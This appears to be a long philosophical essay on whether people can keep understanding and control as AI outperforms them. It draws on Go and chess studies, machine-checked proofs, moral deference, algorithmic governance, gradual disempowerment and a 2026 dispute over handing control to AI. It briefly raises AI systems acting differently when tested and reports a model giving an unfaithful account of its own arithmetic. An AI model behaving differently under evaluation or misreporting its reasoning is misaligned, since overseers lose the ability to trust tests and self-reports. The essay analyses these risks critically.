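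Testing an instrument where people can check its results justifies trusting it elsewhere only if it behaves the same way in both places. Light from Jupiter passes through a lens just as light from a building does, and opticians could explain more and more of why. There is no such assurance with a neural network, as shown by the program that judged X-rays by the space above patients' shoulders. An AI system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a telescope can't do. And people still have to interpret what a telescope shows them, whereas a system that recommends a policy has already done much of the interpreting.

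New ideas may also arrive faster. *The Legibility Problem* notes that scientists took generations to absorb ideas as strange as evolution and quantum mechanics, and suggests that AI could compress such changes into years or months. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) warns of a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". Neither outcome is certain, and having many more correct answers may eventually help people understand more. But while answers come faster than people can absorb them, people will have to act on some they haven't understood.

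The sceptic is right about factors and largely right about proteins, since people can test the results much as they tested the telescope. The sceptic's reply is weakest for long-term policy. Researchers could try to test a policy adviser on the past, for example by giving it only information from before 1962 and asking how the Perry children would turn out. This would be worth doing, but few long experiments of that quality exist, and it is hard to keep every trace of their results out of the training data. A system that passed would also only have shown that it could predict the lives of people who grew up in the 1960s, while the officials would want to know about children who are four today.

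## What can people learn from machines that outdo them at games and mathematics?

Games and mathematics are good places to see what people gain from more capable machines, because machines now outdo the best people in both fields and success is often easy to judge. A game of Go produces a winner within hours or days, and a computer can often settle whether a proof is valid, whereas it takes decades to find out whether a way of teaching four-year-olds worked. People might just collect the machines' results, or they might learn some of the knowledge behind them.

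### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Other programs stronger than any person came out in 2017, and professionals could study with them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined whether professionals then played better. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the player's move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If these were 48 and 51 per cent, the move scored 97 out of 100, because the difference was three percentage points.

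The scores stayed almost flat for 66 years and then climbed. An ordinary move was about 0.6 points better after the programs arrived. That sounds tiny, but the study covers the first sixty moves of each game, and a player makes thirty of those, so the gains add up to something like 18 points. (KataGo's estimates assume very strong play from then on, so the advantage between two human players would be smaller.)

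Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues looked in each game for the first move that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move tended to come sooner. Such moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than familiar ones, but after 2016 they were only about 0.1 points worse.

The professionals seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Their improvement remained when Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also showed up after move 20, by which time nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before. And players replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

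This is good evidence that players learned something they could apply to new positions. It doesn't show that they could explain why the new moves were better, since a player can improve by feel. The study had no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave the cause open. Still, another cause seems unlikely, because the improvement came at just that moment after 66 flat years.

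Scientific American adds that the improvement may not be enough to beat the programs consistently. Yet in 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo by slowly encircling one of its groups of stones, a threat the program failed to detect. Nobody had noticed this weakness by watching KataGo win. Another program found it by searching for it, and Pelrine learned the trick from that program's games. So even a program that outplays every champion can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

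### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract AlphaZero's chess knowledge and teach it to people. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games.

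When AlphaZero analyzes a position, it searches many possible continuations and rates one highest. The researchers compared the activity inside its neural network along that continuation with the activity along worse ones. They looked for the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger in the top-rated continuation (or consistently weaker, if the plan was to avoid something), and called this a concept.

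Most of these patterns were useless for teaching, because people already knew them or because they fitted only one position. For each pattern, the researchers therefore gave example positions to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and kept the pattern only if the examples helped that version with new positions of the same kind. They also dropped patterns that they could describe just as well using ones from human games. Fewer than 2 in 100 passed both tests.

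Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
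| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later, so the detour was not the wasted move it appears to be. The grandmaster called the idea clever once he had seen it.

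Four people are a very small sample, and no other grandmasters practised on unrelated puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the four may partly have learned to expect strange moves, although world champions look for them anyway. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives more detail on what didn't transfer. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their familiar strategies more. One grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle about having more space but fewer pieces, then missed the right move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

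Most of these concepts have no name, and the researchers doubt that their descriptions capture them fully. The grandmasters seem to have picked up a knack from examples, much as an apprentice does. They can now use it without the program, whereas the apple grower forgot how damp soil should feel. But the researchers chose concepts that could be taught, so the experiment doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero has learned is beyond any person.

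### A proof that nobody could read through

Mathematicians had to decide how to treat a machine's results long before machines outdid them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share one. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements could be made smaller and still need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. A computer spent more than a thousand hours checking the arrangements, which nobody could have done by hand.

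The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko thought the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), he argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning they could go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody had surveyed this proof. People believed part of it because of the output of a computer run, which is the kind of evidence an experiment provides. Tymoczko concluded that if the theorem counts as proved, mathematics now rests partly on experiments.

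Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematical genius named Simon. Simon first publishes ordinary proofs, then starts leaving out parts he says are too long to write down. The other Martians respect him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko granted that people had better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon, but he thought the two kinds of trust had a similar form.

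Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof lets people find out that it is valid but isn't part of what makes it valid. On this view, a computer simply lets people check longer proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that experience had always played a part in proof, since anyone who adds up a long column of figures relies on memory and a steady hand. Both replies seem right if the question is whether the theorem is true. The mistakes readers later found in Appel and Haken's work were in the part done by hand and small enough to repair.

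In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston suggested that few people had really doubted the theorem, and that the dispute was mostly about their wish to understand why it was true. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and by that standard a thousand hours of computing had achieved rather little. Tao (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *Mathematics in the age of AI*.

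### What a proof checker guarantees

Appel and Haken's critics had to trust a program written for that one proof. Today mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which every definition and proof step is code. However long the proof, a small core program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

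A proof assistant's kernel checks the proof, but not whether the theorem in the code is the one people had in mind. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, a type that has no negatives. Someone who overlooks this convention may state a theorem that means something different from what they intended, or is much easier to prove, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

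Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposed four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Programs can largely answer the last three, but the first requires people who understand both the mathematics and the code.

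A successful check also doesn't show that an explanation accompanying the code is correct. AI systems often write a proof in English and then translate it into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the English version. The theorem can still be true, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the English one. But a reader who studied the English version to learn why the theorem is true might learn an invalid argument.

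### Seventeen million lines

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, more than 370 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to Buzzard's November post *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. One referee spending two weeks on each of the roughly 400 papers without such code would need about fifteen years, and a tired reader can easily miss a sign error.

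The Riemann hypothesis was resolved the following month. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how prime numbers become rarer among larger numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number. If the hypothesis is true, roughly the first half of the estimate's digits are correct, however large the number is.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). There was no readable paper. Alpöge first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the true figure was about 60,000. He also suspected that most of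 the material was unnecessary (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

A person who read one line every five seconds, forty hours a week, would need more than eleven years to read the code for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in about half an hour, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Within a day, maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains their confidence. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved that statement. Several checkers written in different programming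 languages had accepted the proof, working from an exported copy so that no malicious code in the original could interfere with them.

This is much better than "Simon says", because the Martians had only Simon's word, whereas anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks. A kernel may be only a few thousand lines long, so a person can read it and understand why it rejects invalid steps. People can therefore know that the theorem is true without understanding Claude, or even the proof, as long as somebody understands the checker. Claude still counts as an assisting system here, though people could check its result only with another program.

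That day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. It was posted a year earlier than planned, and within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. This made the proof that people could read less certain than the other one.

### True, but why?

Buzzard summed up the result by saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, thought the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected that distilling its ideas would take years.

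Alpöge and his colleagues released two other results on the same day, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked all three by how well people understood them. A proof about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, came first because people could read it. A new Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear, but somebody still had to write it up properly. The Riemann proof came last. Volunteers had begun trying to extract its strategy in an online forum for Lean users, though the moderators soon limited the discussion to the code. Tao took some comfort in having a human author to ask.

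Experts can come to understand a machine's proof much more quickly. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn set to work on it, and less than two weeks later Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that experts had made sense of it. The proof was easier for them to understand because it combined well-known ideas and relied partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered.

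Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would call the Riemann proof an answer but not yet a solution. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede stress that ideas without a complete proof cause trouble too. Critics complained that one of Thurston's own major results, announced without a full proof, had become a roadblock for other mathematicians.

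Tao goes further and proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk about a result shouldn't publish it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. "Incomplete" fairly describes such a proof by the standard of what mathematicians want, but it understates what they gained in November. Hundreds of papers work out what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an unproven assumption, and their authors didn't have to read any of Alpöge's code.

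People can also lose something when they get an answer without the reasons behind it. In a post written a few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) wrote that the problem matters little for weather forecasting, since engineers already know well enough how far they can rely on the equations. He thought its value lay mostly in what people would learn by solving it, and he feared that an AI solution might spoil it as a source of further advances. Thurston had seen something similar happen without machines. He wrote that in the 1970s he proved results about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians left the field, thinking he would soon finish it. He later decided that he had given them too many theorems and too little help in understanding how he thought.

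Tao expects machines to get better at explaining their proofs, but says that their papers now often explain trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also worries about writing that is too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants universities to credit a new and well-motivated explanation much as they have credited a new proof.

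Lean can't check whether an explanation has worked. One test is whether people can then solve new problems without the machine's help. Schut and colleagues used a version of this test on the grandmasters, who had to solve new puzzles without AlphaZero. Mathematicians will have learned something from the Riemann proof if they can use its ideas to prove a theorem that Claude hasn't already proved.

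### Where checking is expensive

The Riemann proof is another exception to Premise 2, like the factors of a large number. It gave people knowledge without understanding, on firmer grounds than the good track record that reliabilism requires. The games suggest that understanding, or at least skill, can follow later. But Go players and chess grandmasters learned under unusually good conditions. A professional can try fifty variations in an evening and immediately see the program's evaluation of each, while someone who designs schooling for four-year-olds may see only one result in a career.

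These machines also became so good partly because their results are easy to check. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games against itself, and the rules of chess determined who won each one. Developers can train a model on mathematics similarly, by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof. They can't do this for advice about schooling or foreign policy, so they have less to train and test a system with in those fields. Williams raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

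People also agree in advance about what counts as winning a game or proving a theorem. If an AI system recommended a way of teaching that raised people's earnings at forty but made their childhoods less happy, no checker could determine whether it had succeeded. Even in mathematics, people had to decide how to state the Riemann hypothesis before Lean could check that Claude had proved it.

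## Can people still choose the ends if they cannot follow the means?

Mathematicians decided what to prove, and Claude supplied a proof that nobody has read through. A common answer to the worry about autonomy is that people could divide other work the same way. They would decide what they want, let machines work out how to get it, and still govern their own lives even if they couldn't understand the machines' methods.

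The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave a version of this answer in 1911. Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, quotes his view that civilisation advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking about them. Whitehead compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle and should save for the decisive moments. On this view, someone who lets a program file her taxes can give more thought to deciding what to do with her money.

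The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people may not use the thought they save for anything important, and may get worse at thinking. He cites experiments from the 1970s in which people remembered things better if they had done more mental work while learning them, which is thin support for such a broad claim. But even people who stay as sharp as ever can't separate goals from methods as neatly as Whitehead's answer requires. One of Danaher's examples is asking an AI assistant to find the best restaurant in the area. The request seems to set the goal, but it leaves the program to determine what "best" means, and the program may go by star ratings when the user cares about being able to hear her friends.

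### Wanting what the tools can do

Winner worried about people's goals as well as complexity. In passages that Mars Hill Audio reprints from *Autonomous Technology*, he describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. They come to value speed, efficiency and precise measurement for their own sake, even in parts of life where these would once have seemed out of place.

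Suppose a primary school wants its pupils to enjoy books, so it buys a program that listens to them read aloud and scores their speed and accuracy. At first the teachers treat the score as a rough sign of progress. Then the school sets a target of 110 correct words a minute, and the teachers drop the weekly story hour because it doesn't raise anyone's score. Eight years later, a new teacher describes a good reader as a child who reads 110 words a minute, though nobody ever decided that enjoying books no longer mattered.

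The officials who counted bombed bridges in North Vietnam kept their goal, although they couldn't tell whether they were reaching it. The school has replaced its goal with one that the program can measure, and it is doing well by that standard.

Winner thought this happens partly because of how institutions set up their choices. When the school's governors compare two reading programs, they have figures for each one's cost and average gain in reading speed, but none for whether the children like reading. Winner also took from Ellul the idea that people stop discussing their ends just when their means become most powerful, because they assume they already know what they want. This is hard to test, and farmers who did whatever their parents had done may not have examined their ends much either.

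New means can also give people new things worth wanting. Nobody wanted to play the piano before pianos existed, and it would be odd to call the new desire a loss of autonomy. The school's case is worse because nobody compared the new goal with the old one, and the teachers who bought the program would probably have objected if they had foreseen the change. But anyone could have pointed the change out to them, so the school meets the minimum condition that Buijsman and colleagues set for an authentic change of values, that people can in principle become aware of it. This suggests that the condition is easy to meet.

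### Goals come with side effects

In a comic essay by Charles Lamb, villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and afterwards they burn down a house whenever they want more. The American philosopher John Dewey used the story to argue that people can't judge an end apart from the means. Roast pork is a reasonable thing to want, but not if getting it requires burning down a house.

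Similarly, suppose a town council asks an AI system to halve road deaths, and the system finds three plans that would do it.

| Plan | Deaths a year | What else would change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Nothing |
| Lower speed limits everywhere | 4 | The average journey takes six minutes longer |
| Close the centre to cars | 4 | Some shops lose customers |
| Put a tracking device in every car | 4 | The council can see where everyone drives |

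A council that has only said "halve road deaths" has not chosen between these plans, though residents may care a great deal which one they get. To choose, the councillors need to know how each plan would affect things people care about. They also need some evidence that the system's predictions are good, but they don't need to know how it made them. Premise 2 requires more than this. The information the councillors need resembles the table of changes that would have helped Nora, the applicant whom the hiring program rejected.

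But any plan for a whole town has thousands of effects, and whoever chooses the three or four to list in the last column is already judging what matters. If the system chooses them, it may leave out the tracking because nobody told it that people mind being tracked. The councillors could catch this omission with a little thought, but they would struggle to catch one in a plan for the national economy that no economist could have devised.

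People also find out what they want by trying to get it. A man who dreams of owning a restaurant may work in a friend's kitchen for a month and discover that he prefers having people round to dinner. If a machine had set up and run the restaurant for him, he might have taken years to realise that he didn't want it.

### Taking someone's word for what is right

People who struggle to choose their own ends could ask a machine about those too. They often do well to defer to a better judge of facts, so they might naturally ask why values should be different.

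In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether she should eat it. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. She knows that her friend is trustworthy, so she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which is the ability to follow and give moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. Eleanor can't say why eating meat is wrong, so she won't know whether it is also wrong to wear leather shoes or eat mussels.

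Hills thinks good character requires this understanding. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, she holds that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", whereas Eleanor only has access to one. Hills concludes that adults have strong reasons not to defer to others on moral questions, though probably with exceptions.

In *Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch argues that people should sometimes defer to someone who is more likely to be right, because they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal. Suppose a manager has to decide whether it would be unjust to dismiss an employee who hid an old conviction. Looking back, she thinks she got three in ten such decisions wrong, and that a colleague would have got only one in ten wrong. If she relies on her own judgement so that she can act with understanding, the employee's risk of injustice rises from one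 in ten to three in ten, and it is hard to see why he should bear that extra risk for the sake of her character.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that Eleanor gets only knowledge from her friend, but argues that this makes her belief less than ideal but not bad. That seems right, since Eleanor can give up meat today and work out the reasons next week, or ask her friend for them.

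But deferring about values is riskier when the adviser is a machine that people use every day. Nobody can check whether eating meat is wrong the way they can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. The manager could judge her colleague only by her own later opinions. If she had been discussing such cases with an AI system all year, those opinions might have drifted towards the system's, as people's views about social media did in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. She would then agree with it more and more often, and might take this as proof that its advice was good. Eleanor's friend may be wrong too, but other people consult different friends, whereas millions may consult the same model.

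Deferring about values also affects a different part of autonomy. A patient who takes a cardiologist's word about her heart still decides whether she would rather put up with the irregular heartbeat or the tiredness. If she asks a system which of these she ought to mind more and accepts the answer, it is less clear that the end she pursues is her own. It may become her own if she later comes to see why it matters. Until then, she has exercised her autonomy mainly in choosing which source to trust.

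### Good decisions that citizens can't contest

Public decisions are harder to justify than private ones because they also bind people who disagree with them. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about government that relies on algorithms to collect and analyse data and to make or shape public decisions. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if people can understand and take part in the procedure behind it. If algorithms make this impossible, decisions can lose their legitimacy even when they are good. He compared this to a familiar objection to rule by experts, that knowing better than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher thought that refusing to use such systems would mean giving up real benefits, but he was not confident that people could find a good way of living with them.

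Suppose a county has to close ten of its forty village schools, and a fully opaque system chooses which. Under its plan, pupils learn more and travel less than under any plan the officials could devise. Parents in one village ask why their school has to close, and the officials can say only that this plan scored best. The parents may accept that some schools must close, but they cannot show that the system left out the new houses going up nearby, or that it gives too little weight to keeping villages alive, because nobody can tell them what weight it gives to anything.

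Even if only a good result mattered, the parents and the county might still disagree about what a good result is, and a more accurate system wouldn't settle that. A vote or a hearing gives the losing side some reason to accept a result they still think is wrong.

Danaher seems to ask too much if he wants ordinary citizens to understand every public decision. Hardly any voters can follow the models that central banks use to set interest rates. Many people still regard these banks as legitimate, because elected politicians usually set the banks' goals and the banks publish reasons that outside economists can challenge. Legitimacy may require only that somebody can follow the decision on the citizens' behalf, much as, under Premise 2, people can rely on someone else who understands. The county's system fails even this weaker test, because nobody can follow its decisions for the citizens.

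### When institutions stop needing people

Contesting a decision does little good if the institution has no reason to listen. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems depend on their work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second influence because they have never seen a society without it.

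Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly to earn money from customers, who get most of their own money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay workers. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

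People could lose influence over their government if it no longer depends on their work for its income. Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its taxes from wages and the rest from company profits. A general strike would cut off most of its income, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. If AI takes over most of the work and the share from wages falls to 10 per cent, the government can ignore a strike. People could still vote and say what they want, but they would have less power to insist on it.

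This can happen even if no AI system seeks power or deceives anyone. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Parents and employers will spend less on teaching skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without. The richest companies can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain wealthy but no longer direct the economy, from a worse one, in which people can't afford land or energy because AI systems can use these resources more profitably. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

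Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some support for the argument about states. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much, and many are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies treat them rather well, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depend on workers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people in a state that needed hardly anyone's labour.

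The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* also questions the argument's starting premise. It doubts that civilisation is now organised around human flourishing, asks how anyone would measure this, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. The challenge is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions broadly give people what they want, not that those institutions are just. If the critic is right, people have less to lose than the argument supposes, but they could still lose what they have in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

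Another objection is that people can lose power without becoming worse off. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, and many of their descendants live more comfortably than they did. But those descendants can vote and earn a living in a society that still needs people, and the argument is that these conditions may disappear. The comparison also shows only that people can be comfortable without being in charge, which does little to answer a worry about self-government.

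### The dispute of November 2026

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that nobody chooses. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly argued about whether people should ever hand over control on purpose.

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Supporters say that once the evidence shows self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They would say the same of any system that could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people can.

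The report also listed earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He had told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to leave "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In 2024 he had suggested that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to human scientists. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

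Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026), he thought handing government to AI was "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought companies might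 have to limit how independently AI builds the next AI systems, and slow some uses so that people could adapt to losing jobs.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to Castro, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, so the two men agreed almost word for word on the central question. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond a general commitment and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that the company should keep building smarter AI.

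Observers disagreed about how much Amodei's denial settled. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's own writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026) thought in *Being Against Handoverism* that the denial matched everything Amodei had said in public, and called the Axios report's framing uncharitable because people who use AI at work already leave some decisions to it.

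Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task resembles the one between ends and means, and it has the same problem, because completing a task can involve weighing one value against another. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, but how much the car slows down near a school depends on how its software weighs her time against a child's safety. A program that gives the last intensive care bed to one of two patients is completing a life-critical task, but it is also ranking their claims to the bed. Neither Amodei's distinction nor Wang's and Altman's statements settle whether a hospital may use such a program. All three men oppose letting AI govern society, but they would still have to decide, case by case, which tasks amount to governing.

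Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI whether or not anyone wants one. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this the "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who said he didn't prefer rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived. This is Premise 4, the claim that people would lose too much by giving up the tools, applied to a whole civilisation. Mowshowitz doesn't think a handover is inevitable, but he does think it would be hard to avoid. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent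 AI, and he thinks the companies that oppose a handover have no real plan for avoiding one.

### How quickly could people lose control?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may find promising drugs much faster, for example, but patients will still have to wait years for clinical trials. On this view, even a superintelligent system would not simply remove such obstacles.

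They also doubt that AI research is about to run by itself. They see AI's performance on open-ended tasks falling further behind its performance on tasks with easily checked answers, and in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Choosing goals is about as open-ended as a task can be, so this gives people some reason to keep doing it themselves, at least for now.

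Two of the three had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, granted that AI spreads slowly where safety matters and that test scores can exaggerate its usefulness, but said the two still understated AI's impact. The newer essay answers part of this criticism by treating AI as transformative from the start.

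Slow change would give voters and parliaments more time to notice which decisions they are losing. But it would not stop the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is gradual by definition and which competition could drive for decades. Some delays may also be temporary. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether drug testing could be faster, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Each of these changes might be good. But if a health service speeds up its trials by letting an AI system decide which risks are acceptable, it also gives up a choice about ends, and the patients who benefit may see no reason to reverse that.

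## What would keep people in control without full understanding?

A health service that let an AI system judge risks could still keep some control over it. Staff might learn to foresee where the system goes wrong, check its answers against something else, correct its mistakes, or stop using it. According to Premise 2, foresight and correction require understanding, but bakers managed yeast for thousands of years without understanding it. Most remedies that researchers and lawmakers propose help with only one or two of these abilities, so the choice of remedy depends on which abilities people have lost.

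### Explaining what the network does

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained network produces its outputs. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

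The model had probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, and had learned to add separately. Someone who had only the explanation would have been wrong about how the model added, and the correct answer would have given them no reason to doubt the explanation.

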